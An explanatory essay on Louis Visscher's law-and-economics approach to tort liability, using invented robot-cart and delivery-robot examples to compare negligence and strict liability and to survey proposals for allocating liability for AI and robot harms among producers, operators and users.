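# Louis Visscher's economic analysis of tort liability and its application to AI and robots

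## Visscher's work and the economic view of accidents

Tort law decides when someone who harms another person outside a contract must pay compensation. Lawyers have traditionally explained it through duties and wrongs. Law and economics, a movement that began in the United States around 1960, instead studies how the rules affect behaviour. If a railway or a hospital has to pay for the injuries it causes, it has a reason to prevent some of them. Louis Visscher, a professor at Erasmus University Rotterdam, has applied this approach to Dutch and European tort law since the 1990s. The approach is also relevant to accidents with AI systems and robots, where a manufacturer, an owner and a user may each have had a way to prevent the harm.

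Visscher holds a chair in the economic analysis of torts and damages at Erasmus and works in the university's institute for law and economics, RILE. He also teaches on the European Master in Law and Economics (EMLE). He earned a degree in international economics in 1993, a degree in civil law in 1994 and a doctorate in 2005, all from Erasmus, according to his biography on EMLE's *Rotterdam* page.

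Visscher's doctoral dissertation is still the best introduction to his other work. In *Een rechtseconomische analyse van het Nederlandse onrechtmatigedaadsrecht* ("a law and economics analysis of Dutch tort law"), Visscher (2005) tested whether the main doctrines of Dutch tort law made economic sense, and found that many did. Economists understand negligence by weighing the costs of care against the losses that care can prevent, and he found that this approach fits well in Dutch law. He also found an economic basis for many of the situations in which Dutch law imposes liability without fault. But he judged the damages for fatal accidents much too low, and thought one statutory requirement for liability could be abolished.

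Much of Visscher's later work concerns how much compensation should be paid. If compensation is supposed to steer behaviour, a firm that pays for only half the harm it does will take too little care, however well the legislator chose the rule. *Tort Damages* (Visscher, 2009) is a survey chapter on the subject, and the article *Time is Money* (Visscher, 2014) deals with lost time as a form of harm. *Debated Damages* (Visscher, 2015), his inaugural lecture, argued that Dutch awards for pain and suffering are too low and proposed calculating them with quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health economics that counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. Visscher (2011) criticised the economists' own model of negligence because it leaves out the courts' requirement that the negligence be a necessary cause of the accident.

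He wrote much of the rest with Michael Faure, who works at Maastricht and Rotterdam, including an article on liability for unknown risks. Erasmus University Rotterdam lists among his recent publications a 2025 piece on prevention in Belgian tort law and two from 2026, one on medical liability when resources are limited and one on outside investors who finance lawsuits.

### One accident, several parties

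A hypothetical accident illustrates the theory's few basic terms. A technology firm (the producer) builds robot carts and writes their software. A hospital (the operator) runs a fleet of them to carry medicine between wards. A nurse (the user) sends a cart to the pharmacy. The cart takes a corner too fast and knocks over a visitor (the victim), who breaks a hip.

All four could have made the accident less likely by changing their level of care or their level of activity. The level of care is how much precaution a party takes each time it does something. The firm can test the software that detects pedestrians, the hospital can clean the sensors and cap the speed, the nurse can check that the load does not cover the camera, and the visitor can look up before crossing the corridor. The level of activity is how often or how much a party does something, such as how many carts the firm sells, how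 many trips the hospital schedules, or how readily the nurse sends a cart for something that could have waited. The distinction matters because care never brings the risk to zero, so doubling the number of careful trips will roughly double the number of accidents.

Guerra (2015), in *Essays on the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, distinguishes care from activity slightly differently. Care means the precautions that a court can observe and uses to judge negligence, such as a driver's speed, while activity is whatever the court leaves out of account, such as the number of miles driven. On this definition the boundary depends on evidence, so robots could shift it. If each cart logged every trip and the reason for it, a court could start to examine whether the trip was necessary, and part of what used to count as activity would become care.

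The theory relies mainly on two liability rules. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, meaning the level of precaution the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took due care. If the visitor sues the hospital under negligence, the judge has to decide whether a careful hospital would have run the carts more slowly. If the speed was reasonable, the visitor bears the cost of the injured hip. Under strict liability, the hospital pays even if the speed was reasonable.

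In *Geoorloofde maar gezondheidsbedreigende producten en diensten* (on products and services that are lawful but endanger health), Visscher, Faure and Weber distinguish negligence from strict liability by who weighs the costs of precaution against its benefits. Under ordinary negligence, the judge does. Where the injurer has broken a statutory duty, the legislator did so in advance. Under strict liability, the injurer does so privately, because it bears the cost of both the precautions and the accidents that happen without them.

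### What accident law should minimise

Visscher and his co-authors justify legal intervention by pointing to a market failure. If nobody could sue, the hospital would pay for a better sensor and the visitors would get the benefit, so the hospital would buy too few sensors. It would also run too many trips, since part of their cost would fall on other people. Economists call such a cost a negative external effect. In a Dutch essay on lost time, Visscher describes tort law as a way to get people to take account of the harm their actions cause others.

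Ronald Coase, whose 1960 article many regard as the start of the field, showed that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient arrangement whether or not the law makes the injurer liable. If the hospital owed its visitors nothing, visitors could pay it to slow the robot carts. But nobody negotiates with a cart's owner before walking down a corridor. Accidents between strangers are the standard case in which bargaining is unworkable, so reaching the efficient arrangement depends on the liability rule.

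The aim is not to prevent every accident. Faure and Visscher, in *Rechtseconomie en privaatrecht in de Lage Landen* ("law and economics and private law in the Low Countries"), point out that a speed limit of 5 km/h would probably prevent all fatal traffic accidents, and that people find the price too high. What counts is the total. Say the carts cause one broken hip every ten years, with a loss of €60,000, which makes an expected harm of €6,000 a year. A better sensor costs €2,000 a year and halves the risk, so precaution and expected harm together fall to €5,000. A second sensor costs another €2,000 and reduces the expected harm only from €3,000 to €2,000, which takes the total back up to €6,000. The hospital should buy one sensor and stop there. An expected harm of €3,000 a year remains, and in economic terms nobody has behaved badly when it materialises. (The figures are invented, and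 a real calculation would have to put a price on pain as well, which is where Visscher's work on damages comes in.)

How to deal with the harm that remains is a separate problem, which the American lawyer Guido Calabresi distinguished most clearly. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he divided the costs into three types. Primary costs depend on how many accidents happen and how bad they are, and precautions should reduce these costs by at least as much as the precautions themselves cost. Secondary costs arise after the accident and depend on how the loss is distributed among people. Tertiary costs are those of running the system, such as paying judges, lawyers and the experts who read the cart's log files.

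Spreading a loss can reduce costs in the secondary category, even though the total loss, say €60,000, stays the same. Visscher and colleagues argue that this is because people give up their least important spending first. If the visitor bears the loss alone, she may lose her house. If the hospital pays and recovers the money from 20,000 patients, each of them loses €3 and hardly notices. Insurance, prices and taxes can all spread risk in this way, which lowers the burden of accidents without preventing them.

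Reducing one of the three categories of cost can increase another. Full insurance at a fixed premium spreads the hospital's losses very well, but it also removes much of the hospital's reason to slow the carts down. A court that investigates each accident exhaustively may get the incentives exactly right, but at a cost greater than the harm.

Visscher adopts this division and puts prevention first. He and his co-authors expressly call spreading the secondary goal, and they consider system costs later, as one of several factors in comparing liability rules. In a short article on Covid-19 vaccines, *Over vaccins en immuniteit tegen aansprakelijkheid* (2020), Visscher applies this order to the question of whether governments should take over part of the manufacturers' liability for side effects. He first checks that the manufacturers would keep their incentive to take care, which they do as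 long as they remain liable for the dangers they could have discovered. He then treats the rest mainly as a question of who carries a financial risk. Everybody pays in either case, through health insurance premiums if the companies carry the risk and add its cost to the vaccine's price, or through taxes if the state carries it.

### Repairing a wrong or preventing the next one

This list of goals omits compensation for the victim, which is where the economic view differs most from the ordinary one. On the ordinary view, which philosophers call corrective justice, a tort case is a matter between two people, one of whom has wronged the other and owes repair. If the judgment also changes how other hospitals behave, that is a side effect.

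Visscher notes in his dissertation that Dutch legal writers give tort law three main goals (compensation, prevention and loss spreading). All three return in the economic analysis, but compensation becomes a means. In *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, Visscher (2009) likewise argues that the law shifts a loss from the victim to the injurer only if there is a reason to, and that the reasons lie in the goals of tort law. The concern with how rules affect behaviour is older than the law and economics movement. Faure and Visscher quote a 1930 Leiden dissertation in which W.F. Wertheim warned against focusing on a rule's result in a particular case when what matters is its effect on people's behaviour in general.

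The two views can give different answers in the hospital corridor. Suppose the hospital did nothing wrong, but could have prevented the fall more cheaply than anyone else by moving the carts' route. Economists call such a party the least-cost avoider, and they have a reason to make the hospital pay. A strict believer in corrective justice has none, because there is no wrong to repair. The economic view can also explain why the money should go to the visitor rather than to the state as a fine, which might seem to deter the hospital just as much. Liability creates incentives only if victims sue, as Visscher stresses in the vaccine article, and the prospect of compensation makes them sue. Compensation also relieves one person of a concentrated loss.

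 Faure and Visscher add that economists do not regard tort law as a particularly good compensation system anyway.

Critics also object that efficiency is not the same as justice. The American scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that welfare should replace fairness as the test of policy. Faure and Visscher are more modest, reporting that European scholars mostly treat efficiency as one important criterion among others. A legislature may keep an inefficient rule because it is fair, and economists can then show how much welfare this sacrifices. Faure and Visscher also examine rules that look generous, such as strict product liability. It raises prices for every buyer, but people with high incomes tend to have larger losses and so collect more when they are hurt. Spreading losses through prices can therefore move money from poorer customers to richer ones, and the same would be true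 of a hospital that recovers €3 from each patient.

Visscher (2012) reviewed empirical research on whether liability changes behaviour in traffic and found the evidence contradictory, partly because most of the studies did not properly define and separate their variables. Faure and Visscher later seem more confident that liability affects behaviour, citing research suggesting that accidents become more frequent or more serious when a country replaces liability with no-fault insurance, which pays victims without anyone having to prove blame. The two statements are somewhat at odds. A robot manufacturer with a legal department may plausibly respond to expected damages more readily than a motorist does, but traffic data cannot establish this.

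### From risky activities to robots

Visscher appears to have published nothing on AI, robots, algorithms or self-driving cars, in Dutch or in English. Any conclusion about machines therefore has to come from other economists or from extending his general reasoning.

The reasoning carries over to robots because it does not depend on the kind of activity. It applies wherever an activity brings benefits and risks, and someone can reduce the risks and will respond to the prospect of paying damages. Visscher has used it for vaccines, medical care and traffic. A robot cart clearly brings both benefits and risks. The cart does not respond to liability, but the firm that trains its software and the hospital that sets its speed do.

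People close to Visscher have already applied the theory to robots and AI. He and the economist Francesco Parisi supervised Guerra's doctoral thesis, whose third chapter, "Tort Law for Robots", deals with care and activity levels under automation. In *Liability for robots I* (2022), Guerra, Parisi and Daniel Pi welcome robot technology because they expect machine error to be far rarer than human negligence. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022), Li, Faure and Havu argue that liability rules should give efficient incentives to the people and firms around an AI system. They assumed that such systems would not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future. AI systems have since become much more independent, but this weakens the premise more than the conclusion, because a system that acts without human instruction still has a producer that chose how to test it and an operator that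 chose to run it.

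## Negligence and strict liability: effects on care and activity

Under ideal conditions, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. They lead to different levels of activity, and the difference is larger for robot trips that cost almost nothing to repeat.

An invented example shows both effects. A firm runs a delivery robot on city pavements, and if the robot hits a pedestrian, the loss is 1,000. For the moment, only the firm can influence the risk. Before each trip, the firm can do nothing, run a basic sensor check that costs 3, or run a thorough one that costs 9.

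| Precaution per trip | Probability of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 1% | 10 | 13 |
| 9 | 0.6% | 6 | 15 |

### How much care is due

Write x for the cost of precaution, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of precaution, and L for the loss. Due care is the x that minimises

x + p(x)L

which in the example is 3. If care can vary in small steps, the minimum lies where −p′(x)L = 1, meaning that the last euro spent on precaution saves exactly one euro of expected loss. Faure, Visscher and Weber, in *Liability for Unknown Risks*, define optimal care in the same way, as the point where the marginal costs of more care equal its marginal benefits.

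The American judge Learned Hand stated a version of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A party is negligent if B < pL, where B is the burden of the precaution and pL is the expected loss. Kerkmeester and Visscher (2003) explain in *Learned Hand in Europe* that the economist John Prather Brown later corrected the formula: a court should compare the cost of additional care with the reduction in expected loss that it brings. In the robot firm example, a thorough check costs 9, which is less than the expected loss of 20 without any check, so a firm that ran only the basic check would be negligent under Hand's original formula. It would not be negligent under the marginal formula, because moving from the basic check to the thorough one costs 6 and reduces the expected loss by only 4.

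Judges rarely try to work out the optimal level of care themselves. Kerkmeester and Visscher follow the American scholar Mark Grady, who observed that the claimant names a precaution the defendant failed to take, and the court asks whether it would have been worth the cost. In the Dutch *Kelderluik* case of 1965, a Coca-Cola employee left a café's cellar trapdoor open, and the claimant, who fell in, argued that a few chairs would have blocked off the hole. In a later case, a girl fainted some time after a blood test, and the court thought it too expensive for the hospital to keep enough staff on hand to prevent such falls. Another hospital lost its case because bands or bed rails would have been a cheap way to keep a patient from falling out of bed after surgery.

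If the court sets due care at 3, both rules lead the firm to spend 3. Under strict liability, it bears a total cost of 20 with no check, 13 with the basic check or 15 with the thorough one, so it chooses the basic check. Under negligence, it still bears 20 with no check, but only 3 with the basic check or 9 with the thorough one, because either check frees it from liability. Visscher writes in his survey of tort damages that taking due care and escaping liability is always cheaper than taking less care and paying damages. This result depends on the court finding the right level of care, victims suing and the firm having the money to pay.

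In the textbook model, a negligent firm pays for all its accidents, although half of the robot's accidents would have happened even with the basic check. Under the causation requirement that Visscher describes in *Wrongfulness as a Necessary Cause of the Losses* (2011), the firm pays only for the other half, so skipping the check costs it 10 in expected damages instead of 20. The check costs only 3, so the firm still runs it. If the courts award only 200 for a loss of 1,000, the firm would still take care in the textbook model, because its expected damages without the check would be 2% of 200, or 4. With the causation requirement, the check saves only 2 in damages, so the firm skips it, as it would under strict liability. Low awards, which Visscher has criticised in Dutch law, would therefore weaken both negligence and strict liability.

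The size of the loss may also need adjusting. Franzoni (2025) includes insurers' loading factor, the margin they charge above expected losses, in the calculation of due care. Franzoni puts typical loadings at 30% to 40% and argues that costly insurance and people's dislike of risk justify a higher standard of care. In the robot example, a loading of 40% would raise the value of the thorough check from 4 to 5.6, still below its extra cost of 6.

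### How often to send the robot

Suppose five successive trips are worth 40, 25, 16, 9 and 4 to the firm. Each trip made with due care costs society 13, of which 3 is precaution and 10 is expected loss.

| Trip | Value | Net gain to society | Firm's gain under strict liability | Firm's gain under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 27 | 27 | 37 |
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
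| 4 | 9 | −4 | −4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | −9 | −9 | 1 |

Under strict liability the firm makes three trips, for a net gain of 42. Under negligence it makes all five and earns 79, but pedestrians' expected losses are 50, so the net gain is only 29. The firm is not liable for those losses because it takes due care on every trip. Visscher explains that a careful injurer under negligence leaves the remaining losses with the victim, and so continues as long as the activity is worth more than the cost of due care, x. The firm therefore stops when the value of another trip falls to x, although it should stop when the value falls to x + p(x)L.

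Visscher and colleagues add that when an activity costs the person carrying it out too little, it can also displace better alternatives. Suppose a courier on foot could deliver the fourth parcel without any risk for 8. That costs society less than the robot's 13, but the firm would choose the robot because it costs the firm only 3 under negligence.

### Pedestrians can take care too

The pedestrian can usually take care too. Suppose she can reduce the risk from 1% to 0.7% by looking up from her phone, an inconvenience worth 1 to her. She should look up, because doing so reduces the expected loss by 3. Under negligence she has a reason to, since a careful firm will owe her nothing if she gets hurt. Under pure strict liability she receives full compensation whatever she does, so in the model she keeps looking at her phone. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because real people would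 rather avoid an injury even if they were fully compensated for it. Faure and colleagues also expect the firm to take too much care and carry out too little of the activity if it can make up for pedestrians' carelessness.

The usual remedy is a contributory negligence defence, which lets the injurer pay less, or nothing, if the victim failed to take due care. If the pedestrian would lose her whole claim by being careless, she looks up, because the inconvenience of 1 is smaller than the expected loss of 10.

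Visscher and colleagues say that liability law cannot give both parties the right incentives about how much of an activity to do, because whoever does not bear the loss will do too much. Under strict liability, a careful pedestrian has no reason to consider the risk from robots when she decides how often to walk down a busy street. Under negligence, a careful firm has no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when it decides how much to use its robots. A legislator therefore has to decide whose activity is more important to control. On a pavement, it seems fairly clear that this is the firm's, since there is little to gain from making people walk less.

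### What AI changes

Visscher and colleagues point out that negligence can only encourage precautions that other people can observe and check. In software, much of the care consists of choices about data, testing and design that a judge can hardly assess. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) doubts that courts could determine whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how well vehicles should communicate with one another. Grady's method offers little help, because an injured pedestrian would have to name the precaution missing from the robot's training.

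If the court cannot tell that the robot firm skipped the check, the firm will skip it and still make all five trips. Total costs are then 100 against a value of 94, a net loss of 6. Under strict liability, the firm runs the check and stops after three trips even if the court knows nothing about the check. Courts can also err by demanding too much care. In the textbook model, a firm that sees more than a 60% chance that the judge will demand the thorough check would rather pay 9 than risk liability, even though the extra care is a waste.

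Better records could make negligence more effective. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* models an AI system that acts as a doctor. If the medical record separates the system's errors from the patient's failure to follow advice and from the natural course of the disease, fault liability can achieve the standard ideal. If the record is too coarse, the ideal may be out of reach, because the payment that deters the AI's errors also insures the patient against the consequences of her own unobserved behaviour. Negligence is therefore better suited to a robot that logs everything than to one that does not, provided that the court can understand the logs.

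Since a robot does not respond to liability, the choice of rule also depends on the incentives of the people who make and use it. In *Tort Law for Robots*, Guerra and Pi (2024) extend the standard accident model to an automated actor and find that the efficient rule depends on the stage of technological development. The rule has to balance consumers' incentives to adopt safer machines against manufacturers' incentives to do research. Which of these parties should pay is a separate question. Both make their most important decisions about care before the robot starts operating.

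Robots also make activity much easier to expand. A human courier gets tired and must be paid, which limits low-value trips, but a firm with a fleet of robots can add trips for little more than the price of electricity. If the firm could make ten more trips like the fifth one, it would do so under negligence. Each would leave society worse off by 9, turning the net gain of 29 into a net loss of 61. Under strict liability, the firm would still stop after three trips.

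This is an argument for applying strict liability to machines that are not especially dangerous. A draft set of common European rules confined strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, a limit that Van den Bergh and Visscher criticised as too narrow in *The Principles of European Tort Law*. A slow delivery robot is not abnormally dangerous, but the small risk that remains after due care can add up over enough trips.

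### Shavell's proposal to pay the state

Shavell considers a future in which all cars drive themselves, and concludes that ordinary strict liability would achieve almost nothing there. In a crash between two cars, each owner both causes and suffers harm. Say A and B each lose $25,000. Under strict liability A pays B $25,000 and B pays A $25,000, so each ends up exactly as badly off as with no liability at all. The crash costs society $50,000, but each owner takes only half of that into account. (Visscher reports a similar finding by Jennifer Arlen for people who are both potential injurers and potential victims.)

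In Shavell's example, A counts only half of the accident losses, which affects both how much care A takes and how much A drives. Spending another $1,000 on a safer car would prevent an expected 0.025 accidents. This would save society $1,250 but A only $625, so A does not spend the money. Driving another 1,000 miles causes an expected 0.015 accidents, which cost society $750, but A counts only $375 of that.

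Making manufacturers strictly liable does not help in this model. They recover their damages from buyers through a fee per mile, while buyers receive compensation for their own losses, so the two effects cancel out. Liability based on a vehicle's inadequate safety works better. A manufacturer whose cars are not safe enough has to charge buyers for the damages it expects to pay, and buyers are better off with a safer car. But owners of safe cars still drive too much, because they bear only their own losses.

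Shavell would therefore have each party pay its damages to the state. A would pay $25,000 to the state and receive nothing from B, so A would bear the full $50,000. The same holds if the manufacturer pays the state and passes the cost on through the fee. Both the safety of the car and the number of miles driven would then be at the right level. In principle, this also solves the problem of robots and pedestrians on the pavement. The robot firm would pay for the pedestrian's loss, the pedestrian would bear it as well, and both would choose the right level of activity. Visscher and his co-authors are right that liability cannot get both activity levels right as long as the injurer pays the victim.

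Victims go uncompensated under Shavell's scheme, but he thinks their own insurance can cover their losses more cheaply than tort law does. The scheme is also harder to enforce. Visscher's account relies on victims who sue because they expect compensation, whereas under Shavell's scheme A and B would together save $50,000 by keeping quiet about the crash. Shavell relies on the cars' electronic records to reveal it, and hesitates to recommend the scheme for other accidents. Where injurers and victims are different people, as with the delivery robot, he thinks strict liability with a contributory negligence defence may work tolerably well. The robot's firm already bears nearly the whole loss under ordinary strict liability, so payment to the state would mostly improve people's decisions about where and how often to walk.

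The scheme also depends on assumptions that may not hold for real fleets. Shavell assumes that buyers know how safe the cars are. If they overestimate the cars' safety, the market will not supply the safety he expects without liability, and ordinary manufacturer liability would do some good. He also assumes that the two owners are strangers who decide separately. If one robotaxi company owns both cars, it bears the $50,000 loss even without liability. Paying the state another $50,000 would lead it to spend too much on safety and run too few trips.

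### The case for negligence

Negligence may save legal costs. Visscher notes that it can provide equally good incentives for care with fewer lawsuits, because victims have no reason to sue an injurer who took due care. In the robot example, strict liability produces an expected 0.03 claims over three trips. If the firm still made those three trips, legal costs would have to reach about 433 per claim, on a loss of 1,000, to cancel out strict liability's advantage of 13 over negligence. That is high, but it may be possible in a dispute that requires software experts.

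Strict liability may be the cheaper rule. Visscher and colleagues accept that it can lead to more claims, but expect lower costs overall, because nobody has to prove fault and the more predictable outcome makes settling easier. Visscher's writings thus contain arguments for either rule being cheaper. For opaque software, the argument for strict liability seems stronger, because proving fault is the expensive part.

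Healthcare provides a better argument for negligence. *Medical liability under limited resources* (2026), by Faure and Visscher, deals with healthcare providers that have to choose between treating more people with less care and fewer people with more care. This scarcity affects how the law should weigh precautions. Strict liability would also use part of a limited budget to pay damages for losses that were too expensive to prevent. Faure and Visscher therefore prefer negligence with a reversed burden of proof. They want collective decisions and clear guidelines to determine how resources are allocated, so that individual doctors do not have to make these decisions at the bedside.

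The same reasoning could apply to a public hospital that runs robot carts. A private delivery firm can raise its prices to cover damages, but a hospital with a fixed budget may have to treat fewer patients. Reversing the burden of proof would also help with opaque software, since the hospital would have to show that it took due care, though the judge would still have to understand the evidence.

The activity argument for strict liability also assumes that the injurer receives all the benefits of its activity. Suppose the fourth robot trip carries medicine and is worth 9 to the firm but 15 to society. It should go ahead, because 15 is more than 13, but under strict liability the firm cancels it. *Liability law, Defensive medicine and Healthcare quality* (Chopard, 2025) finds a similar problem in a model of hospitals that receive a fixed payment per patient, where strict liability can discourage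 them from treating most high-risk patients.

Many critics of liability worry most about innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, show with a simple model why the effect can go either way. A technology brings an expected profit b, injures someone with probability r, and costs the firm H in expected liability when it does. The firm's effort to replace an old technology O with a new one N then equals

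(b<sub>N</sub> − b<sub>O</sub>) + (r<sub>O</sub> − r<sub>N</sub>)H

A higher H increases the effort to develop a new technology if the technology is safer, and reduces that effort if it is riskier. Liability could therefore slow the development of a faster robot while speeding up work on one that detects pedestrians better.

Galasso and Luo review evidence consistent with this. Among large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984, firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research, except where those costs were very high. In their own study of 1985 to 2005, they found that medical device patents fell by 15% on average when states capped damages for non-economic harm such as pain. The decline was greatest in fields where doctors were most likely to face claims, which suggests that doctors had less use for devices that reduced their risk. The caps did not seem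 to affect the most valuable patents.

Medical implants show the opposite effect. After Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million, while DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants. Other suppliers withdrew from the market, and over the next five years implant patents fell substantially compared with patents for other medical technologies. Congress exempted such suppliers from most liability in 1998.

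None of these studies compares negligence with strict liability. Malpractice claims are based on fault, and DuPont lost money even though it was not liable. The studies therefore give little reason to think that strict liability in particular would hold back useful AI. They do show the danger of legal exposure far out of proportion to a firm's revenue, which Galasso and Luo think could also affect companies that supply components for AI systems and robots.

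## Which party should pay: producer, operator or user

When several parties could have prevented an accident, the simplest economic answer is to hold liable the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Calabresi saw a practical advantage in this, because a court only has to identify the party best placed to judge how much precaution is right, rather than make that judgment itself. Since that party pays for the accidents, it has an interest in taking the right amount of precaution.

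This example returns to the hospital's robot carts and uses invented figures. The producer could reduce expected harm by 8 by spending 2 on a software update. For the same reduction, the operator would have to spend 6 on someone to watch the busiest corridor, and the user would have to spend 10 on a nurse to walk beside the cart.

| Party that pays for the harm | Its response | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
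| Producer | Spends 2 on the update | 2 |
| Operator | Spends 6 on supervision | 6 |
| User | Takes no precaution and pays 8 in damages | 8 |

The producer should pay. But charging the hospital would be a smaller mistake than the table suggests, because the hospital has a contract with the producer and could offer it 4 for the update, which would leave both better off. The visitor has no contract with either, but the parties that make and run the cart usually deal with one another, and much of the disagreement about AI liability is about how well those dealings work.

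Suppose the harm comes from one corridor where the floor is often wet, and only the hospital knows about it. The producer can no longer remove the danger for 2. It could only slow down every cart it has sold, at a cost of 20, so if it were liable it would pay the 8 and leave the carts alone. The hospital can deal with the corridor for 6, so it should pay. Visscher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to victims who know something relevant about themselves. Someone with a weak back who goes bungee jumping should not be able to claim from the organiser for the resulting back trouble.

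The test works less well when two parties must both take care. Suppose updating the carts' software costs the producer 2, dealing with the wet corridor costs the hospital 6, and each precaution prevents a separate 8 of expected harm. Both are worth taking, since together they cost 8 and save 16. If only the producer is liable, nobody deals with the corridor. If the two share all damages, the producer will update the software only if it bears at least a quarter of them (2 out of 8), and the hospital will act only if it bears at least three quarters (6 out of 8). A 25/75 split just meets both conditions, but no split would if the hospital's precaution cost 7. A negligence rule avoids this problem because a hospital that ignores the corridor can be liable for the full damages, while the producer is still liable for accidents that happen when the hospital has been careful.

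### The possessor of a defective thing

Long before robots, Dutch and Belgian law faced a version of this problem in custodian liability, which makes a person pay for harm from an object under that person's control. De Mot and Visscher (2014), in *Efficient court decisions and limiting insurers' Right of recourse*, compared strict liability with negligence for such cases and asked whether judges interpret "defect" and "custodian" so that the party best able to prevent the accident pays.

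That test gives reasons both for and against making the possessor of a robot cart pay. The hospital maintains the cart, decides where it runs and can take it out of service, and an injured visitor can easily find the hospital. But if the cart's software fails to recognise people in dim light, the hospital probably cannot discover the flaw or repair it. Making the hospital pay would then prevent accidents only indirectly, by giving it a reason to use the cart less or put pressure on the producer.

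The Dutch Civil Code fits this reasoning fairly well. It imposes strict liability for movable things only if they are defective, so the possessor of a pistol is not strictly liable just because pistols are dangerous, but may be if the safety catch fails. If a defect that was already there when the product came onto the market causes personal injury, the victim generally has to claim against the producer. The hospital would then be liable for a worn brake, and the producer for bad pedestrian detection. Liability is harder to assign when software changes after the sale, since someone has to establish whether the defect came from the original cart, a later update or the hospital's own settings.

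Belgium applied strict liability no matter who brought the claim, but in the Netherlands an insurer that had paid the victim had to prove negligence to recover its money. The law firm CMS's *Recourse possibilities of insurers are limited in the Netherlands* gives the example of a warehouse that burns down because of a defective heating system. The property insurer cannot use strict liability to recover its payment from the system's producer.

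This seriously weakens incentives. If a visitor's hip injury costs €60,000 and insurance pays €45,000 of it, the injurer owes only €15,000 under strict liability. The rule does save the cost of lawsuits between insurers, which may be worthwhile if all of them have already spread the loss. But Visscher ranks prevention as the first goal, and an injurer that pays for only a quarter of the harm will take too little care.

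### Three proposals for AI, and a fourth

An EU expert group proposed in 2019 that losses from new technologies should fall on the cheapest cost avoider or the cheapest insurance taker. Li and colleagues start from this debate and ask which liability rule suits each party from developer to operator. They judge the rules by how they deter harm and shift risk. Making the AI system itself liable would do neither well, and critics have pointed out that a system has no money to pay with.

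Li and colleagues point out that the chain of responsibility is hard to sort out because many firms contribute to one system, its decisions are opaque, and its partial autonomy makes it hard to separate the machine's actions from the operator's. They also expect more accidents in which everybody behaved properly, and under a negligence rule the victims bear those losses.

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose "manufacturer residual liability" for these accidents. A negligent operator pays, a negligent victim bears the loss, and if both were careful the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can show a defect. An operator is negligent if, for example, they ignore the robot's alerts, skip maintenance or use a medical robot on the wrong patient. The proposal does not cover robots that run without any human control. It also treats the manufacturer as a single firm and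 does not address how the programmer and the hardware maker should split the damages.

In the model, the operator takes care x on each of w trips, and the victim takes care y on each of z occasions. The manufacturer spends r on research. Expected harm is

(wz/r) · p(x, y) · L

where p is the probability of an accident before the effect of research, and L is the loss. Care costs money on every trip, but research costs r only once, because a safer algorithm stays safe however often the robot runs. The efficient research budget satisfies (wz/r²)pL = 1, which gives r = √(wzpL). With four times as many trips, the manufacturer should therefore spend twice as much on research, and expected harm per trip falls by half. The exact numbers depend on the convenient form of the equation, but the general point is sound: the more people use a robot, the more it is worth spending to make it safe.

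Under the rule, if operators and victims are careful, the manufacturer pays for both the research and the remaining harm, so it spends the amount on research that minimises the sum of the two. Operators and victims take care because they would bear the loss if they were careless.

Activity levels are harder to control, because a careful operator pays no damages and so might run too many trips. To limit this, Guerra and colleagues rely on the manufacturer to pass its expected liability on in the price of the robot. That would work well if the manufacturer charged per trip, but a hospital that has bought a cart outright pays the same whether it runs one trip a day or fifty. Careful victims also have no reason to limit their own activity, because they receive full compensation. Guerra and colleagues therefore describe the result as second-best.

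Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, consider a doctor advised by an algorithm that predicts whether a patient has cancer. The doctor has to judge whether treatment would help if the prediction is right. Courts cannot observe how hard the doctor thought about this, so they cannot apply a negligence rule. The law can only decide what share of the damages the doctor and the manufacturer each pay. In this example, the victim is passive, and both the doctor and the manufacturer can afford to pay.

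Obidzinski and Oytana find that the doctor should bear all the liability if the doctor knows how accurate the algorithm is. A doctor who pays for every mistake will think carefully, and will also pay more for an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. The manufacturer then has the right incentive to invest in accuracy, although it never pays damages. The price has the same effect here as the bargain between the hospital and the cart producer.

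The bargain can fail if the doctor trusts the algorithm too much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrong prediction causes a loss of 1,000, and that the manufacturer could lower the error rate from 4% to 2% at a cost of 10 per use. Society would save 20. But the doctor believes the error rate is 1% and would fall to 0.5%, and so would pay only 5 more for the better version. The manufacturer does not make the improvement. If it bore a share s of the liability, it would gain

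20s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 15s

which exceeds 10 once s is more than a third. Obidzinski and Oytana find that shared liability can improve accuracy in this way, and under certain conditions can even lead the doctor to think harder. It does not always help, and a manufacturer may also respond to the bias by investing too much.

It is unclear how common the bias is. Obidzinski and Oytana cite research in which managers relied too heavily on AI advice, but also a study in which radiologists used it too little and one in which child-protection workers showed no significant bias in either direction. A legislator could therefore hardly set one liability share for all these professions.

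De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that users cannot see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. In their model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer buys access to a generative model and can check, with some effort, whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output. If the expert is liable, they have the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest because buyers won't pay extra for accuracy investments they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert has less reason to check.

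De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should pay only where liability would lead the expert to check and checking is critical. Once models are accurate enough, checking is no longer worthwhile and the developer should pay. Before that point, a somewhat better model can lead experts to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule, similar to that of Guerra and colleagues, under which the developer pays only if the expert has checked the answer. This further narrows the case for charging the expert, but courts must be able to tell whether the expert checked.

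| Proposal | Who should pay | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|
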